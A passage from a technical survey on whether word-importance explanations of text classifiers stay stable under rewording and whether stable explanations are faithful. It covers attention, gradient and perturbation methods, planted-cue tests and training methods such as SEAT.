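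Neither Kasa and colleagues nor Khatri measured rationales, and a gradient can magnify rounding errors, so their figures can't serve as a noise floor for word scores. One has to measure that floor directly by computing the rationale of each unchanged text with several batch sizes and padded lengths. If the lowest correlation among these runs is 0.97, rounding alone could explain a correlation of 0.98 after a rewording. The model and its number format should be the same throughout. Compressing a model to lower precision changes the model itself, and Rabbi (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, found that accuracy did not reliably show whether explanations had stayed stable.

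For methods with a random component, such as LIME, researchers can also use repeated runs to correct for noise. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) treats a measured attribution as a reproducible signal plus independent noise. Under that assumption, dividing the correlation between attributions before and after a rewording by the correlation between repeated runs estimates what the first correlation would be without noise. If two runs on the same text have a correlation of 0.80 and runs on the original and reworded texts have a correlation of 0.60, the corrected value is 0.75.

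### An order of checks

The cheap checks should come first, because a mistake in the measurement can imitate either of the other causes.

1. Compute the rationale of the original text twice under identical settings, then with other batch sizes and padded lengths. If these runs differ as much as the two texts do, stop and fix the measurement.
2. Check the word matching, and look at the scores of the words that changed places. If they were nearly tied, the new order tells us little.
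3. Compare the class scores before the softmax. A large change means that the model weighed the evidence differently, and the rationale should probably change too.
4. See whether all the gradient scores grew or shrank by the same factor. If so, only the scale changed. For a single attention head, compare the log ratios of the untouched words.
5. For gradient times input, mix the old and new gradients and embeddings to find out which of them moved the scores.
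6. Remove the same untouched word from both texts and compare the drops in the class score. If the drops differ clearly, the model's reliance on that word has changed. If they are about equal but the word's rationale scores differ a lot, suspect the attribution method. Repeat this with pairs of words, since removing one of two redundant words may have no effect.
7. If the method is the suspect, follow the gradient from the old embedding to the new one, or compare the attention layer's outputs. A sudden turn in the gradient, or a large shift in attention with almost the same output, supports the suspicion.
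8. Before blaming a type of model or method in general, repeat the comparison on several classifiers trained with different seeds.

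## Testing whether a stable rationale is a faithful one

Researchers often treat stability as a sign of faithfulness. Yin and colleagues, for example, use it as one of their criteria for a faithful method. Jacovi and Goldberg spell out the reasoning behind this practice, which runs as follows:

1. Two texts are similar, and the model gives similar outputs for them.
2. The model therefore reasoned similarly about both.
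3. A faithful rationale reflects the model's reasoning, so the two rationales should be similar.
4. If they differ, the method that produced them is unfaithful.

The second step is the weak one because a stability test needs similar decisions to come from similar reasoning, and a model can reach the same answer in different ways. The assumption behind this step also includes the converse, that similar reasoning on similar texts leads to similar decisions, which few people would dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the question of whether the assumption holds to later work.

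*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that BERT classifiers learn to largely ignore the text of a film review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Suppose such a classifier recognises ratings only in digits, and it reads "Superb acting, 9 / 10" and then "Superb acting, nine out of ten". It calls both reviews positive with the same confidence, but it relies on the rating in the first and on "superb" in the second, so a faithful rationale has to change. A method that marked "superb" both times would be perfectly stable but wrong about the first review.

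A stable but unfaithful rationale is even easier to produce. Ranking words by their position, like the earlier rule that marks the first three words of every text, gives the same result when any one word is replaced with a synonym.

### What follows from a change, and from no change

A simple inequality covers all of these cases. Suppose that each text $x$ has a correct list of scores $t(x)$, which describes exactly how much the model relied on each word. (This is a simplification, because "relied on" can mean several things.) Write $e(x)$ for the error of the rationale $A(x)$, meaning its distance from $t(x)$. For any distance $d$ on which a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

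$$\big|\,d(A(x),A(x')) - d(t(x),t(x'))\,\big| \;\le\; e(x)+e(x')$$

The two errors together are at least as large as the gap between how far the rationale moved and how far it should have moved:

| Rationale moved by | Correct scores moved by | The two errors together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | at least 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | at least 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | could be zero |
| 0 | 0 | could be zero, or very large |

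Researchers hope a stability test will catch rationales that change when the model's reasoning does not. If two rationales are 0.5 apart, for example, and the reasoning behind both predictions is the same, at least one rationale has an error of 0.25 or more, although nobody can tell which. But a stability test measures only the change in the rationales, so instability counts against a method only if separate evidence shows that the reasoning stayed the same. One such piece of evidence is that the class score drops equally when the same word, one the edit left unchanged, is removed from both texts.

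The second row is the review with the rating, where a stable rationale is the faulty one. The last row includes the ranking by position. Its errors can be any size without making it less stable, because they are the same in both texts and cancel when the two rationales are compared.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that their assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since a proof would require checking a huge number of examples, perhaps every possible input. But adding more examples would not be enough, because the ranking by position passes the stability test on every synonym swap. They also derive a second requirement, that dissimilar decisions should get dissimilar interpretations, which ordinary stability tests don't check. The control pairs in a good test set, such as "not good, bad" and "not bad, good", partly test it.

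They also object to treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. Any rationale simplifies what the model did, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would rather know whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or group of similar texts. By that standard, a single unstable pair matters little, even if the model's reasoning demonstrably stayed the same. The method should be judged on how large such errors are and how often they occur.

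In their survey of definitions, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) treat stability and faithfulness as separate properties. They attribute some instability to the curvature of the model's own function, but point out that an explanation can also change faster than the function does, in which case the explanation method is at fault.

### Stability and faithfulness scores for the same methods

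Yin and colleagues scored each method on stability and on three measures of faithfulness, so their results show whether the two go together in practice. Two of the measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over removing or keeping the top 10% to 50% of the words. The third, which they call sensitivity, leaves every word in place. They add noise to the embeddings of the top-ranked words only and search for the smallest amount that changes the label. If a little noise is enough, the model must depend heavily on those words, so lower is better. These are the averages for BERT on SST-2:

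| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.208 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.286 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| Gradient norm | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.371 | 0.814 | 0.336 |
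| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | −0.343 |

In the first four rows, comprehensiveness falls as stability rises. Gradient times input breaks the pattern by doing badly on everything.

The results for the BiLSTM on news items are the clearest warning that a stable rationale may not be faithful. Gradient norm had a stability of 0.812, one of the better scores, but its comprehensiveness was 0.061, compared with 0.062 for random scores, and it did slightly worse than random on sufficiency. Integrated Gradients was about equally stable, at 0.815, but its comprehensiveness was 0.657.

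Yin and colleagues tested eight methods on BERT and nine on the BiLSTM. Besides the methods in the table, these include DeepLIFT and some new ones that follow the model's gradient for several small steps. Their published averages give the following Spearman correlations across methods, without the random baseline and counting lower sensitivity as better:

| Classifier and dataset | Comprehensiveness and stability | The same without LIME | Sensitivity and stability |
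|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| BERT, AG News | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | −0.46 | −0.23 | 0.38 |
| BiLSTM, Yelp | −0.17 | −0.31 | 0.47 |
| BiLSTM, AG News | −0.29 | −0.17 | 0.31 |

Eight or nine methods are very few for a correlation. Two unrelated rankings of eight methods would have a correlation of at least 0.74, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. The methods are also not independent, since some are close variants of others. A single method can change the result considerably. Without LIME (second column), the correlation for BERT on AG News rises from 0.26 to 0.89. Leaving LIME out can be justified, because its random sampling lowers its stability score in a worst-case search, but such justifications are easy to find after seeing the results. For the BiLSTM, the correlation is negative with or without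 LIME. The safest reading is that stability does not reliably predict comprehensiveness.

Sensitivity looks more encouraging, with six positive correlations out of six. But gradient norm has a built-in advantage on this measure. If the class score is roughly linear near the text and has to fall by $m$ to change the label, the smallest sufficient noise on a set of words $r$ is

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in r} \lVert g_i \rVert^2}}$$

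where $g_i$ is the gradient for word $i$. The words that need the least noise are the ones with the largest gradient norms, which is exactly how gradient norm ranks them. Gradient norm and one of its close variants come first and second in both sensitivity and stability for BERT on SST-2 and Yelp. Without these two, the three correlations for BERT fall to 0.54, 0.26 and 0.03.

Comprehensiveness is also biased. LIME and the method that removes one word at a time do well on it, as expected, because they calculate their scores by removing words and the test also removes words.

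The toy model from the first section shows that sensitivity and comprehensiveness can rank words differently and both be right. "Superb film" has a score of 4, and suppose the label changes at 0. Changing the label takes a shift of 1.33 in the embedding of "film" or 1.79 in that of "superb", so "film" is more important by sensitivity. But removing "superb" lowers the score by 4 and removing "film" lowers it by only 3, so "superb" is more important by comprehensiveness. The model is more sensitive to small changes in "film" but depends more on the presence of "superb". Yin and colleagues give a similar example, a positive review that contains "hate". Removing the word would hardly affect the prediction, but replacing it with a more negative verb might change it.

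### Problems with removing words

If removal scores are unreliable, a weak correlation with them is little evidence against stability. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) argue in *Robust Infidelity* that these scores are unreliable. They ranked the words of each text by importance using Integrated Gradients, then hid them one at a time, most important first, until the predicted label changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of words they had to hide, and a text whose label never changes contributes zero.

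One of their examples is a phrase from a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier called positive with a probability of 99.1%:

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1% |
| The ___ images and solemn words | 97.6% |
| The ___ ___ and solemn words | 96.4% |
| The ___ ___ and ___ words | 71.7% |
| ___ ___ ___ and ___ words | 86.0% |
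| ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ words | 94.8% |

The ranking looks sensible, since hiding the top three words lowered the probability the most. But the label never changed, so the rationale gets the worst possible score. The probability rose again as more words were hidden. Training on ordinary reviews does not teach a classifier to treat a row of blanks as neutral. Crothers and colleagues also found that the classifiers' internal vectors for masked texts moved away from those for real ones.

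The scores varied a lot between equally good classifiers:

| Dataset | Classifier | F1 | Fidelity | Texts whose label never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% |
| Toxic comments | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% |
| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% |

About 91% of the toxic-comment texts are inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa's unchanged predictions are arguably a strength, but they produce a low fidelity score.

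Crothers and colleagues conclude that removal scores cannot show which of two models is easier to interpret, but remain meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. The correlations above meet this condition because they compare methods within one classifier. I still would not trust small differences between methods, because each method removes different words, and some of the resulting broken texts may disrupt the classifier's predictions more than others.

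A recent proposal tries to repair the test itself. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness by two conditions that one can check. The first is agreement: the scores must predict what happens after a specified change to the input. With $\hat\Delta$ for the predicted change in the class score, $\Delta$ for the observed one and $\xi$ for the error one is willing to accept,

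$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

The second requirement is validity, which means the model's training must have included the kind of change made in the test. Researchers at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models, train their model to restore hidden words, so its training already includes texts with hidden words. Developers could give a classifier the same benefit by hiding random words during training. But this produces a different classifier, and the test then applies to the new one, which helps only if people actually use it.

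Neither condition involves stability, but agreement offers a good way to judge an unstable pair of rationales, by checking whether the scores predict the effect of removing a word in both the original text and the reworded one. In the toy model, the gradient-times-input score for "film" is 3 in "superb film" and 2 in "splendid film". Each score matches the drop from removing the word, so the rationale was right both times even though it changed.

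The result depends on which change to the input is tested. Removing both words of "superb film" lowers the classifier's score by 4, but their gradient-times-input scores add up to 7. Integrated Gradients gives the words 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 4, but neither score matches the effect of removing that word alone. Anyone who claims that a rationale is faithful should therefore state what its scores are supposed to predict.

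### Changing the attention weights instead of the text

The best-known dispute about faithfulness concerns attention. Researchers in this dispute mostly kept the text fixed and changed the attention weights directly. Their experiments are easy to mistake for stability tests, in which the text changes and the model computes new weights.

Jain and Wallace (2019) began this line of testing in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained BiLSTMs with a single attention layer. In one negative film review, much of the attention was on the word "waste", which looks like a good explanation. They then replaced the attention weights with a set that favoured other words, such as "was", and left the rest of the network unchanged. The output was 0.01 with both sets of weights.

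They did this systematically in two ways. First, they shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the typical change in the output, which was often small even when one word had held most of the attention. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and new weights came close to its maximum of 0.69. They argue that if "waste" and "was" can both appear to be the reason for the same output, neither heatmap explains it.

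It helps to see why such weights are so easy to find. In a classifier with two classes, the last layer turns each word's vector $h_i$ into a single number $c_i$, and the class score depends on the attention weights only through $\sum_i \alpha_i c_i$. Take three words with these values:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_i$ | 2 | 2 | −1 | |
| Original weights | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
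| Changed weights | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The average film review in the longer of the two collections has 179 tokens. The attention weights must sum to one and give the right class score, so up to 177 of them can vary independently.

Rewording an input can cause the same kind of shift in attention. In a BiLSTM, two words may have similar vectors because both carry information about a neighbour such as "superb". The model then relies on "superb" whichever of the two words it attends to, so a shift in attention from one to the other is misleading. In this case, instability would count against attention as a rationale.

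Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradients, which they computed with the attention weights held fixed. The average Kendall correlation was about 0.4 for single-sentence film reviews and only about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler network, where each word's vector depends on that word alone, it was 0.69 for the reviews and about 0.65 for the posts. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the original network mixes neighbouring words before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace stress that gradients are not the ground truth, so a low correlation cannot show which of the two is wrong.

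Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith also changed the attention weights of trained classifiers, setting some of them to zero. Serrano (2024) summarizes the result in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*. Larger attention weights tended to have larger effects on the prediction, so they gave some indication of what mattered, but a ranking based on gradients often predicted those effects better than the size of the weights did.

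Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computes them. No trained model had produced the alternative weights, and the search had found a separate set for every text. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to disagree. For each text, the new model $a$ had to match the predictions $\hat y$ of the original model $b$ while moving its attention as far away as possible:

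$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the total variation distance between the predictions, and KL measures how far apart the attention weights are. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on moving the attention.

On long film reviews, one such model had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original attention, about what one would get by moving 58% of the weight to words that had none before. Its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, and its F1 was as good. But producing such a model was much harder than changing the weights text by text, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call the earlier result a considerable exaggeration.

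They also tested whether the weights contain useful information. They trained a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours, and fixed how much weight it gave to each word. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
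| The original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The model trained to disagree | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary. The weights from the models trained to disagree did worse than equal weights on the two sets of film reviews, but better on the two sets of medical records. (These models had a higher $\lambda$ than the one above, and on the diabetes records the model had become noticeably less accurate.) However, this tests whether attention picks out useful words, and a model can rely on words that are not useful, so the result is better evidence that attention is a guide to the task than that it is a faithful account of the model.

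Another of their checks, which should be routine, was to retrain the LSTM with the same attention weight on every word. On news items, F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960. When a classifier performs almost as well without learned attention, it is poorly suited to testing whether attention explains anything, and its stability results are also hard to interpret.

This dispute has the same logical gap as the argument about stability. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the trained-model test to another assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, finding two models with the same predictions but different attention would show that attention is unfaithful. But the model trained to produce different attention may also reason differently, in which case its attention should differ.

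Later work suggests that the answer depends on the task and on training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention in question answering and in deciding whether one sentence implies another. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), extra training on predicting hidden words made it harder to find alternative attention weights that did not change the predictions.

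Attention can also be nearly the same when the outcome is different. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests a language model told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, attention on the forbidden word in the instruction, averaged over many heads and layers, was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it did not. The averaging could hide a difference in a few heads or layers, but the result is still a good reason not to read similar attention as similar reasoning. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal rather than a direct indicator of what information the model uses.

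### Planting a cue with a known answer

These arguments would be easier to settle if we knew what the model relied on. To arrange this, Bastings and colleagues inserted a made-up token into copies of some ordinary training texts and labeled each copy according to its token, with one token for positive and another for negative, regardless of the review's content. They also planted two harder cues. In one, the token determines the label only if a second special token is present. In the other, the order of two tokens determines the label.

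Two checks show that the classifier uses the cue. It classified at least 99.7% of new texts with a cue correctly, while a classifier trained on the original data got 50% of the same texts right, no better than guessing. The evidence that the model relies on the cue therefore comes from its behaviour, not from what people think it should rely on. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using such human judgements to test faithfulness.

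The score is precision, the share of the cue's tokens that appear at the top of the ranking. The table sets it beside the stability scores from Yin and colleagues, who trained their own classifiers on SST-2. The two-token cue is the one that needs a second token to be present:

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | BERT, stability | BiLSTM, one token | BiLSTM, two tokens | BiLSTM, stability |
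|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.850 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.860 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.729 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.767 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.336 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.692 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.458 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.563 |

For BERT, gradient norm is both the most stable method and the best at finding the cue. For the BiLSTM with a two-token cue, the more stable the method, the lower its precision. With four methods, this exact reversal would happen by chance once in 24 times, and Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so it may not replicate. But gradient norm clearly did poorly on the BiLSTM, where its precision of 0.50 means that it typically found only one of the two tokens.

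LIME was unstable in the worst-case search, yet it ranked the single token first for 98% of the texts. Yin and colleagues compared whole rankings, so low-ranked words could lower its stability. They also ran LIME with fewer random samples. With only 100 samples, its precision in the planted-cue test fell to 0.89.

The low scores for Integrated Gradients on BERT may come from the baseline. On all nine combinations of dataset and cue, its precision with a zero baseline was the same as that of gradient times input. BERT rescales each embedding to a standard size before its first layer. If one shrinks the whole embedding, including the part for position, by a factor $\alpha$, the class score $s$ stays the same and the gradient grows by $1/\alpha$:

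$$s(\alpha e) = s(e) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla s(\alpha e) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla s(e)$$

Every gradient along the line from zero then points the same way, so averaging them gives the same ranking as gradient times input. This would explain the match, although the paper does not discuss it. Yin and colleagues attributed the output to the word embeddings alone, which could be why the two methods behaved differently in their tests. Precision on the single token rose from 0.29 to 0.71 when the baseline was the embedding of BERT's mask token.

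Planted cues have also exposed a weakness of gradients on images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images from two blocks, one with a handwritten digit that determines the class and one with a meaningless pattern. The digit was at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. In ordinary networks, the gradients highlighted both blocks, so the highlighting would hardly change if the blocks traded places, although a correct rationale would move with the digit. The gradients of networks trained to resist adversarial attacks highlighted only the digit.

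A made-up token is a much simpler cue than most of what a classifier learns, so a method that finds it may not find more complex cues. Gradient times input found the single token every time in long film reviews with the BiLSTM, but its precision with two tokens was 0.35. Serrano's thesis examines how the choice of test sentences can also skew experiments with known answers.

Planted cues can test stability and faithfulness together, because they supply the premise that ordinary stability tests lack. One could do it like this:

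1. Choose two made-up words that both mean "positive", say "zorp" and "blick", and two more for "negative". Plant one of them in each of a set of training texts and label those texts accordingly.
2. Confirm that the classifier follows the cue even when the rest of the review points the other way.
3. Reword the rest of a text and leave "zorp" alone. The top word should still be "zorp". If it isn't, the method is at fault, because the cue still decides the label.
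4. Delete "zorp" and put "blick" somewhere else in the text. The label stays the same, but the top word should now be "blick". A ranking by position will usually fail here.
5. Report the precision before and after each change next to the stability score. A method with perfect stability and a precision of zero has found the same wrong word twice.

The words other than the cue have no known correct order, so the comparison should include only the top-ranked word, or the top two for a two-word cue.

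## Making rationales more stable and checking what is lost

If a classifier's rationales change too easily, a developer can keep the classifier and compute the importance scores differently, or retrain it so that its attention or gradients vary less. Either approach can greatly improve measured stability, but that measurement alone can't show whether the rationales have become more accurate or have just stopped responding to the text.

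### Averaging gradients over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise $z$ to the embeddings many times and averages the gradients:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(e) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla s(e+z)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[s(e+z)\big]$$

The second equality shows that the average of the gradients is the gradient of an average score, so SmoothGrad exactly describes a blurred version of the classifier, not the one that made the prediction. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) builds its theory of smoothing on this kind of blurring. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) introduces the term "explanation gap" for the difference between the explanations of such a substitute model and those of the original.

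Blurring removes sudden jumps in the gradient but not steady changes. In the toy model, where the score is $u_1v_1 + 2u_2$, the noise cancels out, so the gradient for "film" still shrinks when "splendid" replaces "superb", as it should.

The size of the noise, $\sigma$, controls how much the gradient changes. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, proved two bounds for image classifiers. As $\sigma$ grows, the explanation depends less on which examples the network trained on, but it can move further from the plain gradient, by an amount proportional to $\sigma$. They call this distance a fidelity error, although it doesn't measure how closely the explanation matches the model's reasoning. Their stability result concerns retraining the network, so it doesn't directly apply to rewording the input. On text, Yang and colleagues found SmoothGrad only slightly more stable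 than gradient times input.

SmoothGrad also adds randomness that a plain gradient doesn't have. For the earlier function $s = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1.01, 1.00), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an average gradient of about (0.53, 0.47). With only 50 noisy copies, about three runs in ten would rank $x_2$ above $x_1$ instead. Using the same noise for the original and the reworded text largely avoids this, as long as the words keep their positions.

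A few extreme gradients can dominate an average. If five noisy copies give a word scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0, the mean is 1.16 but the median is 0.2. In *Is your explanation stable*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) therefore compute a confidence interval for the median and average only the scores inside it. On images, this changed faithfulness at the original input only slightly but greatly improved "robust faithfulness", which they measure over a neighbourhood of noisy inputs. The improvement is unsurprising because the method summarises such a neighbourhood. On text, they tested the method with LEMNA, an explanation method for recurrent networks, and all their measures improved.

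### Taking several small steps

The method that Yin and colleagues call VaPGD also combines gradients from several nearby points, but it chooses the points by moving downhill. It repeatedly shifts all the embeddings in the direction that lowers the class score, then scores each word by how far its embedding has moved:

$$e^{(j)} = \mathcal{P}\Big(e^{(j-1)} - \eta\,\nabla s\big(e^{(j-1)}\big)\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{VaPGD}_i = \big\lVert e_i^{(t)} - e_i \big\rVert_2$$

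Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{P}$ pulls the embeddings back if they leave a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around their starting point. Yin and colleagues took 50 steps with $\eta = \varepsilon/5$, and chose $\varepsilon$ from four values between 0.1 and 2.2 using 50 development texts. With a single step, VaPGD ranks the words exactly as gradient norm does.

Three steps of size 0.1 in the toy model, ignoring the limit on distance, give:

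| Text | Class score before and after | First word moved | "Film" moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb film | 4 → 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| splendid film | 4 → 1.55 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

"Film" ranks above "superb" but below "splendid", so the extra steps reproduce the flip that gradient norm showed. The published results are also close to those for gradient norm:

| Classifier and dataset | Stability, gradient norm | Stability, VaPGD | Comprehensiveness, gradient norm | Comprehensiveness, VaPGD |
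|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.850 | 0.853 | 0.371 | 0.373 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.798 | 0.832 | 0.273 | 0.285 |
| BERT, AG News | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.251 | 0.256 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.196 | 0.229 |
| BiLSTM, Yelp | 0.887 | 0.901 | 0.139 | 0.166 |
| BiLSTM, AG News | 0.812 | 0.815 | 0.061 | 0.113 |

VaPGD was the most stable method for both classifiers without lowering comprehensiveness, which rose slightly in every row. But a gain of 0.003 on SST-2 is very little for a method that needs 50 backward passes instead of one. On the BiLSTM, VaPGD was not significantly more stable than gradient norm on Yelp or AG News in t-tests, and its comprehensiveness remained low, far below that of Integrated Gradients.

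The same steps help much more when the score is a dot product. Yin and colleagues also tried PGDInp, $(e_i - e_i^{(t)})^\top e_i$, which corresponds to gradient times input. For BERT on SST-2, stability rose from 0.336 to 0.605 and comprehensiveness from 0.257 to 0.390. In the review "A very funny movie.", gradient times input gave every token a score close to zero and had a comprehensiveness of 0.33. PGDInp gave "funny" clearly the highest score and had a comprehensiveness of 0.90.

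Yin and colleagues suspect that the gradient is nearly zero at such inputs and that moving away from them restores the information. The softmax can't be the only cause, because with two classes it shrinks every word's gradient by the same factor, which leaves the order of the words unchanged. Adding up gradients from several points may also reduce the cancellation between coordinates that makes dot products erratic. In this case, the rationale became both more stable and better at finding words that the model needs.

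### Training on perturbed embeddings or attention

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier's predictions robust. At each step, the program finds the small change $\delta$ to the embeddings that raises the training loss $L$ the most, and then trains on both versions:

$$L(e) + \lambda\, L(e + \delta)$$

A smoother model should have steadier gradients. Subhash and colleagues write that adversarial retraining can therefore improve both the stability and the faithfulness of gradient-based explanations. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations. But adversarial training doesn't always make rationales more stable. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, an adversarially trained BERT had less stable rationales than two ordinary classifiers.

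Attention needs separate treatment, because a classifier can give steady predictions while its attention moves around. Kitada and Iyatomi applied adversarial training to the attention weights themselves, adding the worst-case $\delta$ to the weights instead of the embeddings. They also tried a version with random noise. Hu and colleagues reimplemented these methods and compared them with their own, Stable and Explainable Attention (SEAT). These are the results for BERT on SST. Attention change is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and prediction change is on the scale that Hu and colleagues print:

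| Training | Attention change, embedding noise | Attention change, one synonym | Prediction change, one synonym | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.005 | 0.315 | 3.655 | 0.912 |
| Adversarial, embeddings | 0.267 | 0.175 | 0.065 | 0.910 |
| Random noise, attention | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.128 | 0.893 |
| Adversarial, attention | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.157 | 0.907 |
| SEAT | 0.0000003 | 0.0000016 | 0.028 | 0.907 |

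Adversarial training on the embeddings made predictions much steadier, but it also made attention shift about 50 times as much under embedding noise. Training on perturbed attention did far better. Hu and colleagues object that this method never requires the new attention to resemble the original, so the new attention may no longer explain the predictions. The synonym results for the modified kinds of attention are nearly the same as the noise results, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

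Some approaches need less computation than adversarial training. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues train a model so that its top-ranked features stay in place, without searching for a worst-case change at every step.

### Stable and Explainable Attention

Hu and colleagues start from a trained classifier with attention weights $a$ and look for replacement weights $\tilde a$. Write $y(a)$ for the predicted probabilities when the attention layer uses the weights $a$. The replacement has to meet three conditions for every text:

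| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| The predictions stay close to the original ones | $D_1\big(y(\tilde a),\, y(a)\big) \le \gamma$ |
| The top $k$ words largely stay the same | $V_k(\tilde a, a) \ge \beta$ |
| Disturbing the new weights barely changes the prediction | $D_2\big(y(\tilde a),\, y(\tilde a + \delta)\big) \le \tau$ whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert \le R$ |

$D_1$ and $D_2$ measure differences between predictions, and $V_k$ is the top-k overlap. The overlap jumps when two words trade places, so a program can't follow its gradient. Hu and colleagues replace it with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}k}$, which averages the absolute differences between the two lists of weights over the top $k$ words of each. The training objective adds the three parts together:

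$$\min_{\tilde a}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_1\big(y(\tilde a), y(a)\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}k}(a, \tilde a) + \lambda_1 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le R} D_2\big(y(\tilde a), y(\tilde a+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

They set $k = 7$, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 1000$. At each training step, an inner loop searches for the most damaging $\delta$.

With one synonym swap on SST, the divergence fell from 0.315 to 0.0000016, roughly 1/200,000 of its former value. Raising or lowering every weight by about 0.35% would produce a divergence that small. F1 on SST fell from 0.912 to 0.907, and on the other three datasets it stayed within 0.005 or rose. However, Hu and colleagues used F1 on the test texts to decide when to stop training, which can inflate all the F1 scores.

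Such a low divergence is encouraging, but it may partly reflect flatter weights, which lower the divergence even when the ranking of words is no more stable. Suppose a swap changes three attention weights from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), a divergence of 0.147. If we mix 10% of these weights with 90% equal weights, they change from (0.37, 0.32, 0.31) to (0.32, 0.37, 0.31). The divergence falls to 0.0018, about 80 times smaller, but the top word still changes. Rank correlations or top-k overlaps between the original and reworded texts would reveal such changes in ranking.

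The result is also hard to reconcile with the second condition. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence satisfies the triangle inequality. So if a swap changes the old attention by a divergence of 0.315 and leaves the new attention unchanged, the old and new attention must differ by a divergence of at least 0.08 on at least one of the two texts. Yet Hu and colleagues report that the top-7 overlap with the old attention reached 93% on SST during training. The new attention may resemble the old on the original texts but not on the reworded ones, or 0.315 may be too high, for the reasons given earlier.

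Hu, Wang and colleagues published an extended version, *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms*, in an IEEE journal in May 2025. It adds a second definition, SEAT++, designed to make the interpretation itself more stable under perturbations, and again reports almost no loss of accuracy.

### What the third condition rewards

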